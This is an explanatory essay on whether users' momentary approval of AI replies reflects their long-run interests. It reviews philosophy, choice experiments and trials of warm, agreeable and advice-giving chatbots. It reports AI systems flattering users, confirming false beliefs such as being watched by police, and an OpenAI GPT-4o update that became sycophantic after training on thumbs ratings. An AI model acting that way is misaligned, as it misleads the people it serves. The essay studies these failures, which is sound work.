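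The inside view can also mislead. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* applies Sobel's objections to a proposal for having an AI work out what people would want. In the discussion of the paper, one participant says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. An adviser should know how strong the craving would be without sharing it. Sobel also worries that a near-perfect adviser might find an ordinary life so poor that death looked preferable. The same participant replies that the adviser can predict how the actual person would experience an improvement and judge it by that, rather than by comparison with the adviser's own condition.

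These replies seem good enough for most of what people ask an assistant. For example, a person can compare two fixes for a login page without experiencing two different lives. Sobel's objection is stronger when the advice would change what the person cares about, as with a religious conversion or the decision to have a child.

In 1995, Connie Rosati raised a different problem: the adviser may care about the wrong things. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel empathy to fully understand how this hurts them. If the woman has none, she may have no more reason to follow the adviser than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. The adviser would have to appreciate both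 a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness from within, which would require a personality so changeable that it had no preferences of its own.

Norlin replies that this objection counts only against *full* information. An account that requires everything the woman is capable of knowing doesn't change her character, and Rosati might accept it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. A woman who would like to be kinder already has something in common with an empathetic adviser. Beaulieu's argument helps with people who hold such an ideal, but not with those who are content to be blunt.

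In practice, the worry about alien tastes applies most when one person judges on behalf of another. A user who learns three facts about rents is still recognisably the same user, but a paid annotator who imagines a wiser version of that user may substitute the annotator's own tastes for the user's. Desire-based accounts are meant to prevent this. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, they start from the intuition that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person living it.

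### Three accounts of long-run interests

*Long-run interests* are what is good for the user over the period in which a reply has effects. Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person, and their answers fall into three groups.

On the *pleasure* account, or hedonism, a reply serves the user's interests if it leads to a better balance of good over bad feeling. This is the total utility of the cold-water experiment, extended to cover every later consequence. On the *informed-desire* account, a reply serves the user's interests if it brings about what the user would want knowing the relevant facts. Railton's adviser is one version of this account. On the *list* account, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, and many also include pleasure.

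Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) decline to choose between such doctrines in *Position*, which calls for an optional assistant mode aimed at long-term well-being. They take well-being to be a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes rather than their mood, and point out that a woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy. Leaving the choice open is a sensible way to start building such a mode, since the doctrines agree about most ordinary cases, such as that a reply that prevents a heart attack is good.

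### Four cases

The differences show when the three kinds of judgment diverge. Consider four exchanges:

- **Comforting flattery.** A user shares some weak poems, and the assistant calls them ready for publication.
- **Harsh but useful criticism.** The assistant tells another poet that the rhymes are forced and shows how to fix them.
- **Harmless fun.** A user spends an hour getting the assistant to write limericks about a cat.
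- **An undiscovered false belief.** A user asks what a dead father meant by an ambiguous letter. The assistant says confidently that he had forgiven the user. He hadn't, and nobody will ever find out.

The table gives the likely verdict on each.

| Case | Momentary judgment | Remembered judgment | Reflective endorsement, with the facts | Pleasure account | List account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
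| Flattery | Good | Good, until the rejections arrive | Bad | Depends on how much the rejections hurt | Bad for knowledge and achievement |
| Criticism | Bad | Mixed; better if the poems improve | Good | Depends on whether the poet recovers | Good |
| Fun | Good | Pleasant but faint | Good, unless the user feels guilty about it | Good | Good if pleasure or play is on the list |
| False belief | Good | Good | Probably bad | Good | Bad if knowledge is on the list |

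Critics of momentary ratings usually have flattery in mind. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the assistant says the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Still, people may endorse some kinds of comfort on reflection. The night before a funeral, an informed adviser might want the user to hear something kind about their eulogy and leave the editing for later.

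Reflective judgments can be mistaken about fun. People asked to judge their choices carefully may give the answer they think a serious person would give, and mark down an hour of limericks that did them no harm. A developer who trained an assistant only on such ratings might make it rather earnest.

Because the user has a false belief, the reflection they can actually carry out differs from an ideal adviser's. They could think about the letter every day for thirty years and still approve of the assistant's answer, because they don't know the fact that would change their mind. Defenders of the pleasure account will say that nothing bad has happened to this person. Anyone who disagrees must accept that something can be bad for a person without ever affecting how their life feels.

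The informed-desire account has no column of its own in the table. Its verdict is the fourth column, by definition.

### Why a test needs another yardstick

Suppose a developer wants to know whether reflective ratings track users' interests better than momentary ones. If the developer defines interests as what users would endorse on reflection, reflective ratings are better by definition, regardless of the data. The same problem arises if the developer compares several quick rating methods and keeps the one that best predicts what users say after a month's thought. This would show which method best predicts reflective judgments, but not whether those judgments are a good guide to users' interests.

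A believer in informed desire has a partial reply. Real reflection is always limited, so a user's considered rating is only fallible evidence of what the fully informed adviser would want. But under the informed-desire definition, only more information and more reflection can reveal an error in that rating.

The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, presses a deeper version of the problem. People put fresh batteries in a watch because they want it to match a time that doesn't depend on it. If the reading on the watch *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, why correct the desires that come from ignorance or haste? The natural explanation is that ignorant desires miss something that was already good for the person, but someone who thinks informed desires make things good can't easily say that.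 One answer is that people themselves want to act on the facts. Lonnie, for example, wants milk only because he wants to feel better. This answer works well for mistakes about means, but less well for a change in what someone ultimately cares about.

A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute but needs a measure besides the ratings being tested. There are four candidates, and all have drawbacks.

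| Yardstick | What it can pick up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the program runs or the café is still open | A user can succeed at something they should not have done |
| Well-being scales | Changes in how life is going as a whole | One reply rarely moves them measurably |
| Regret | Whether users wish they had acted differently | It depends on luck and on finding out what happened |
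| Reversed decisions | Whether users go back to the old job or delete the code | Some decisions are too costly to undo, and circumstances change |

Task success is the most independent of the four, since a test suite's result doesn't depend on whether the programmer enjoyed the session. For personal advice, it is often unclear what the task was. An assistant that helps a furious employee write a scathing resignation letter has succeeded at what the employee asked for, but may not have served the employee's long-run interests.

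Anderson and colleagues suggest two established well-being scales, the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The PERMA Profiler is a questionnaire that covers emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. They also propose optional follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, but concede that such data can be sparse, biased and sensitive. Detecting small effects would also require many users. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs about $16/d^2$ people, where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. If a better style of advice raised life satisfaction by 0.02 standard deviations (an invented figure), the study would need about 40,000 users in each group.

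Life satisfaction is also not a fully neutral measure. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute argues that theories equating well-being with life satisfaction are a kind of desire theory, in which well-being depends on a person's desires about their life as a whole. A developer who checks reflective ratings against a life satisfaction scale is partly comparing one overall judgment with another.

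Regret and reversed decisions are more closely tied to the advice. But a user who sensibly turned down a risky investment may regret it when the price doubles. All four yardsticks fail in the case of the father's letter, because the user feels better, regrets nothing and has nothing to reverse. Only someone who checks the assistant's claims for accuracy could find the fault, which is a good reason to require accuracy separately from any measure of satisfaction.

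### Letting people revise their choices

Economists have tried to study deliberation in the laboratory. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. For each rule, subjects decided whether to have it determine a choice for them, with real money at stake, or to choose for themselves. About 85% accepted each rule. About 10% accepted reversed versions of the rules, which the researchers included to check that people weren't agreeing to everything.

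The subjects then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed the subjects each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. The subjects could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
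|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck regard a choice as a mistake if the person changes it after seeing the conflict. By that definition, nearly half of the violations were mistakes in the subjects' own judgment.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) narrowed the result considerably in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They reanalysed the data with methods that allow for the same person appearing many times, and found that people revised more readily for the standard rule than for its reverse in only two of the six cases: transitivity, and the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change which of the first two a person prefers. When they tested this last rule on 451 new people online, the average revision rate was 21%, against 7% for the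 reversed version. Bayle and colleagues call this a medium-sized effect, notably smaller than the one in the original laboratory data.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd reversed rules had made the standard ones look better. They removed them, let people reconsider all their choices instead of only the conflicting ones, and used lotteries in which breaking a rule could make sense. Here is one of their pairs:

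| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 pays nothing 38% of the time and lottery 2 pays nothing 42% of the time. Under the rule of stochastic dominance, everyone should choose lottery 1. But anyone who chooses it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might still prefer lottery 2 after studying the payoffs at length. In an earlier experiment with the same pair at lower stakes, 42% of subjects chose lottery 2.

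Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. The other 30% were mistakes. Dominance was the only rule for which intentional violations did not clearly outnumber mistakes. So two careful procedures for eliciting second thoughts led to nearly opposite conclusions about what people endorse. The lotteries and rules also differed, so the way people were asked to reflect may not explain the whole difference, but developers should expect reflective ratings to depend on how they ask for them.

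It is also unclear whether people who revise their choices are reflecting. In an online version of the original experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that those with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were twice as likely to change their choices to fit the rule as to drop the rule (36% against 17%). High scorers did both about equally often. People who changed their choices also clicked sooner, after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 for those who dropped the rule. Perhaps they felt strongly about the rule, but they may equally have deferred to it because it looked official, as a rater might defer to a developer's guidelines.

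### Recommending what people ideally want

A person who means to read about pensions but clicks on a celebrity scandal faces a milder form of the conflict in Frankfurt's unwilling addict. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommenders for both sides of this conflict. They asked 898 people how much they would "ACTUALLY" want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They used the answers to train models that predict either kind of preference from a new person's reactions to 42 of the articles. They then recommended one of the remaining ten to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random.

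The two models often made the same recommendation, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 participants for whom their recommendations differed. Everyone eventually read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. Answers in every row except the first are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
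|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the articles chosen by ideal preference less but valued them more. They also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service. This is encouraging for developers because a one-line question was enough to find the difference, without a follow-up a year later. However, the effect on intended reuse was small, and participants did not have to act on their stated intentions to pay or return.

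The procedure changes little besides the standpoint from which participants judge. They received no new information before saying what they would ideally read, and nobody asked them to deliberate. Their ideal preferences are therefore closer to Frankfurt's second-order desires than to the wishes of Railton's adviser, and could rest on mistaken beliefs about what is good for them.

The outcome measures don't show whether the recommendations served readers' long-run interests, since participants answered them straight after reading. The recommender favoured articles with personal finance tips over a paternity scandal. Someone who believes finance tips are good for them will say they would ideally read them, and will probably say afterwards that they are better off for having done so, whether or not the tips are any good. Khambatta and colleagues did not measure whether these readers went on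 to save more money.

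## Where approval in the moment and later outcomes differ in AI use

The readers in the news experiment gave all their answers within minutes of finishing an article. Researchers have since followed users of AI assistants for days or weeks, collecting ratings along the way and measuring outcomes such as loneliness or distress afterwards. Most of these ratings are momentary judgments, or remembered ones given just after a session ends. Almost none of the studies measure reflective endorsement. Approval and later outcomes differ in several of the studies, though usually by small amounts. In some trials, people both liked the AI and benefited from it.

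### Thumbs-up for risky conversations

The largest set of ratings comes from users of Claude. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, is a severe case of distorting beliefs. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of its grades were within one level of a person's grade, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

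Severe cases were rare in the 1.5 million conversations that the team sampled from one week in December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The team studied ratings in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which the user had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than the set as a whole, whether the risk concerned beliefs, values or actions.

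Differences in topic don't seem to explain this, because the pattern was the same in all the domains the researchers looked at. So the average doesn't seem to be low just because, for example, users making coding requests press thumbs down whenever a program fails to run.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened, and here the ratings split:

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up, compared with the average |
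|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of distortion | Above |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment that was not their own | Well below |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below |

Users in the last row had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and written things like "it wasn't me". Users in the second row had come to believe, for instance, that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended.

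The rows in the table describe different conversations, mostly with different people, and nobody in the data rated the same conversation twice. The table therefore doesn't show individual users being pleased at first and sorry later. The low ratings in the last two rows are also partly a result of how the researchers found these cases. They looked for signs that included expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude that they regret listening to it is unlikely to press thumbs up. Users who regretted a message but never came back to mention it don't appear in these rows.

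Still, the second row is informative because these users had been misled and approved anyway, like the person who never learns what their father's letter meant.

### What happens when developers train on approval

Training a model on such ratings might teach it to give the risky replies that users like. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations ending with a user message that could draw a bad reply, such as a request to be told what to do. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a grader marked those that supported disempowerment, for example by settling a moral question that the user should have thought through.

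The test used *best-of-N sampling*, which means drawing $N$ replies and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose that 30% of the replies to a prompt are of the bad kind (an invented figure). If the reward model's scores don't depend on the kind of reply, the kept reply will be bad 30% of the time, whatever $N$ is. If it always scores bad replies higher, the kept reply will be bad whenever the draw contains a bad one, which has a probability of $1-0.7^N$, or 76% when $N$ is 4. If it always scores them lower, the kept reply will be bad only when the whole draw is bad, which has a probability of $0.3^N$, or less than 1% when $N$ is 4.

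With the real reward model, as with the indifferent one, the rate of bad replies changed little as $N$ rose. This result is milder than the thumbs data alone would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the reward model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But the average could also be flat because the model scores the bad reply higher on some prompts and the good reply higher on others. And training with a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes a fault won't remove that fault.

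On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

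The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were therefore probably part of the cause, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect.

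Before launching a new version of GPT‑4o, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

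The episode is weaker evidence about long-run interests than that explanation implies. Neither of OpenAI's posts includes a measure of how users fared, and most consequences of bad advice would take longer than a weekend to appear. The expert testers gave momentary judgments, as the users did, but they knew the company's specification well and had spent a lot of time with the model. When OpenAI decided to act after the launch, it was also monitoring feedback from ordinary users, among other signals. A developer could conclude that it should ask better-informed raters, or more of them, as easily as it could conclude that it should ask later.

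### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave each cigarette as much as ever and enjoy it less. For an AI product, ratings of how pleasant a conversation was measure liking, and counts of return visits are closer to measuring wanting, but neither measures reflective endorsement.

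In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured approval in the moment and later outcomes over a month in 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 had a single conversation. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this direction made the model joke, claim feelings and show interest in the person, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They randomly assigned participants to five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm.

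The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the month-long group.

| Measure | What it captures | Warm compared with cold AI | Over the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging, 0 to 100 | Liking, after each session | 11 points higher at first | Lead fell to 4 points |
| How helpful, 0 to 100 | Momentary judgment of usefulness | No clear difference (+0.2) | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations end | Wanting, asked weekly | 6.0 points higher | Rose, slightly faster for warm AI |
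| Intention to seek AI companionship | Wanting, asked before and after | 5.8 points higher | – |
| Emotional health | Outcome, measured before and after | No difference | – |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold versions' ratings rose by 0.19. So about half of the change came from people getting used to the cold versions, which first impressions had underrated about as much as they overrated the warm ones.

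A developer who relied on the first session alone would overestimate the lead at the twentieth almost threefold, but would still pick the same winner. If both trends continued in a straight line, the lead would disappear after about eleven more sessions, but the study ended before then. Participants also judged each conversation while it was fresh, and nobody asked them in week four what they now thought of the chat they had enjoyed in week one.

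The moderately warm version was the most appealing at the start and also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was closer to that version than to a neutral or very warm one.

The evidence on wanting is more mixed. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, but mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. When the study ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. People also miss their friends, so missing the AI is not in itself a sign of harm. The researchers were more concerned that participants felt less understood by the AI over the weeks, even as their sadness grew.

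In the same study, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Noise alone could produce a similar figure. People's answers vary between sittings for no particular reason, and if the trends were pure noise, each of the four combinations of rising or falling wanting and liking would contain about a quarter of participants. The randomised comparison is better evidence. The pattern was roughly four percentage points more common with a warm AI than with a cold one, or about one more person for every 23 given the warm AI.

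Four weeks of talking to a warm AI did not measurably change participants' emotional health on average. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. Participants felt slightly better just after talking to a warm AI, by an average of 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. In this trial, approval in the moment was a poor guide to later emotional health mainly because it suggested a benefit that did not appear.

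### Agreement that stays popular

Warmth became somewhat less appealing with use, but agreement kept most of its appeal in a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, a neutral version, a version that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal topics, which the researchers chose because agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

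After their sessions, people who used the agreeable AI rated it as more helpful and more understanding than people who used the neutral one rated theirs. They also felt better and were more inclined to act on its advice. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the AI kept no memory between conversations.

People in the agreeable group were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a small but statistically clear difference. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the agreeable AI raised the standard for human company. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the agreeable group this gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

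The social satisfaction result is one of many, and the researchers classed it as exploratory, although they had planned to measure it. Several of their main outcomes showed no effect. The agreeable AI did not make people less intellectually humble, and it did not make them feel less understood by other humans or spend less time with them. Their mood and general emotional well-being were no worse than in the other AI groups.

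The result still suggests that developers can't fix sycophancy by waiting to collect ratings, since ratings from the last session would favour the agreeable AI, just as those from the first did. Asking about usefulness instead of pleasantness wouldn't solve the problem either, because helpfulness ratings also rose when the AI agreed with users. In the trial of warm and cold AI, by contrast, warmth didn't affect helpfulness ratings. Perhaps people can tell a friendly assistant from a useful one, but find it much harder to doubt the usefulness of advice they already agree with.

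In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Direct comparison greatly reduced the error with the cold-water profiles, but here most people still chose the agreeable style after trying all three.

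A shorter trial from Google DeepMind also found growing approval alongside a possible downside elsewhere. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with an AI on five consecutive days. Some used a standard version, some a version that remembered earlier sessions, and others a version that knew their answers to a long survey. All three groups found the AI more useful and more competent over the five days.

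By the end, people in the first two groups, but not the survey group, felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than they had before the study. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the drop could have other causes, such as spending five days thinking about difficult relationships. The difference from the survey group is more reliable because people were assigned to groups at random, but it was statistically clear only for comfort with asking experts. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that an AI working from a file of survey answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

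### Advice that people act on

None of these trials tracked what happened after a user received a particular piece of advice. A UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 people came closer. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who were asked about whatever advice had come up.

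People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial consequences. More than 60% said they followed advice that a grader model rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. These findings rely on self-reports, and some participants may have said they took the advice when they didn't, in order to seem cooperative.

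Well-being was slightly lower in the advice group than in the hobby group straight after the conversation, but there was no difference by the follow-up. Discussing a real problem felt worse than chatting about gardening but did no lasting harm, whereas the usual worry is that AI feels good in the moment and does harm later. Training an AI on users' mood at the end of a session would therefore reward it for steering them away from their problems.

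The trial also collected a remembered judgment by asking people at the follow-up whether the advice had made them feel better. The two groups gave similar answers. People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but this was just as true for advice about hobbies. The question may partly measure how people feel about having done something, so a user who finally called a doctor could give the same answer as one who finally bought a tennis racket.

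Luettgau and colleagues compared one conversation with an AI to another, so the title's claim that AI advice does not improve well-being applies only to that comparison. The trial did not test whether AI advice is better than no advice or advice from a friend. General well-being may also not be a sensitive enough measure to detect the effect of advice from a single conversation.

### When people like it and it helps

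Approval matched benefit in a trial of an AI for people getting over a breakup. In *Can AI help you get over your breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) recruited 254 adults whose relationships had ended, on average, a year and a half earlier. About half had one conversation of around 20 minutes with a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others only filled in surveys.

The chatbot was designed to challenge people's painful beliefs, such as "I'm not good enough". It first asked about the breakup, then looked for such a belief, questioned the evidence for it and offered other ways to see what had happened. Menzel and colleagues worried that a model told to both comfort and challenge someone would mostly comfort them. So they had one call to the model write the reply while a separate call checked whether the conversation had yet identified and challenged a belief.

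| Measure | Chatbot | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|
| Would recommend the app, 0 to 10, on the day | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Would recommend the app, a week later | 55.7% | 22.8% |
| Fall in distress after a week, in points | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| Fall in distress after about a month, in points | 9.8 | 7.3 |

Distress started at about 35 points in both groups. The chatbot's effect was fairly large after a week, at 0.70 standard deviations, but shrank to 0.26 after a month as the control group caught up. The chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, though earlier relief still has value for people in distress.

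The comparison has weaknesses. A third of participants had dropped out by the one-week follow-up. The control group had no conversation, so any sympathetic chatbot might have done as well. Only the chatbot group saw a personal recovery score, which could have influenced how they rated their own distress later. The agreement between approval and benefit also comes from group averages, which don't show whether the people who liked the chatbot most also recovered most. A developer choosing among replies would need to know that.

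A six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app, also had favourable results. The app offers conversations with an AI coach and small tasks, such as complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave it to about half of 486 American students and put the rest on a waiting list. Students with the app reported more positive feelings (by 0.33 standard deviations in week six), a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness than those without it. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change measurably.

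The students' approval here is a remembered judgment. When the researchers asked after six weeks what using the app had been like, 58% mentioned some improvement in their overall well-being. The study didn't compare Flourish with another app, so some of the improvement may come from expecting to improve. Two authors work for the company behind Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

In both trials, the designers had decided what the AI should help people do before they asked whether people liked it. The breakup chatbot kept questioning beliefs even though some participants found its directness uncomfortable, and the app directed students to talk to each other. Approval was a by-product of conversations that had another purpose. It would probably be a less reliable sign of benefit if the developers had adjusted each reply to increase it.

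### Which requests show a gap

The gap is easiest to find when people ask about themselves and those close to them. In the Claude data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distortion. The share was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

Emotional topics also lost their early advantage in the trial of warm and cold AI. In the first session, participants found emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than conversations about British politics. Averaged over the month, the difference in engagement was indistinguishable from zero, and participants rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful. The emotional-topics group also had slightly worse emotional health at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations. Yet this group had come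 to rely on the AI more than the politics group, and the difference grew from week to week.

Users have little chance to check the answers to many personal questions. Sharma and colleagues found that the distorted beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. A user cannot look up, for example, whether a former partner still cares. Other answers can be checked, but only later. In an experiment with an AI shopping assistant, customers learned whether a product had the right features after they had bought it.

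Approval is more trustworthy when the user can test a reply immediately, for example by trying a formula in a spreadsheet. But the low figure for software is not direct evidence that ratings of code are reliable, because the grader was checking for distorted beliefs, values and actions and had no reason to flag code that would later leak passwords. The trials of breakup and well-being apps show that approval and later outcomes don't always differ on personal topics, at least when the AI has a definite task and challenges the user.

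Using AI for practical requests may also make people lonelier, regardless of the quality of the replies. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break. The longer break did not measurably improve mood or broader well-being.

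Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. If the benefit came from those conversations, a user could correctly rate every ChatGPT answer highly, both at the time and a year later, and still be a little lonelier for having asked ChatGPT instead of a colleague.

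## Asking raters to consider consequences

Momentary approval sometimes misleads, and the cheapest remedy is to change the question. Instead of "Which reply do you prefer?", a developer could ask raters "Which reply will leave this person better off in a month?" The answer is a *foresight rating*, which rests on the rater's own prediction of a reply's effects. It costs about as much as an ordinary rating and doesn't require waiting a month. A one-line question made a difference in the news experiment, but those people were judging for themselves and didn't have to predict anything.

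Asking raters to consider consequences helps only if it changes their answers and they predict the consequences reasonably well. Researchers have tested whether wording changes people's answers but have hardly tested whether the new answers are better.

### The score so far and the best possible score

The most controlled tests come from a simple driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, last updated in April 2026), people compared short drives by a delivery van on a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50 and ends the game.

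A rater can judge a drive in two ways. *Partial return* is the number of points the van has scored so far. *Regret* is how far the driver's choices fell short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{score so far} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $V$ is the highest score the van could still earn from a given square. Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination, and there is one coin on the map, in the wrong direction. (The map is invented, but the points follow the game's rules.)

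| | Drive 1: three moves away, the last onto the coin | Drive 2: three moves towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

A rater who judges by partial return (the score so far) picks drive 1, while one who judges by regret picks drive 2. A developer who assumes the wrong rule will misread the choice. If raters pick drive 2 and the developer thinks they are judging by partial return, the trained system may learn that coins are bad.

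The café replies differ in a similar way. Encouragement has an immediate benefit, like the coin, while the value of hearing about rents depends on what the user can do next.

Regret also separates a good decision from a lucky one. In a second version of the game, some squares are tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one close to the destination is a mistake, even if the van comes out in a good place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was still a bad idea. Asking who will be "better off" therefore differs slightly from asking who got the better advice, because a user can be better off through luck.

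### Three attempts to change how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught everyone the rules and the points. They then tried to push people towards one rule or the other by displaying the quantity next to each drive, by training people to calculate it, or by changing the question. Each experiment had a control group that got none of this. The table gives the share of choices that the intended rule predicted correctly.

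| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
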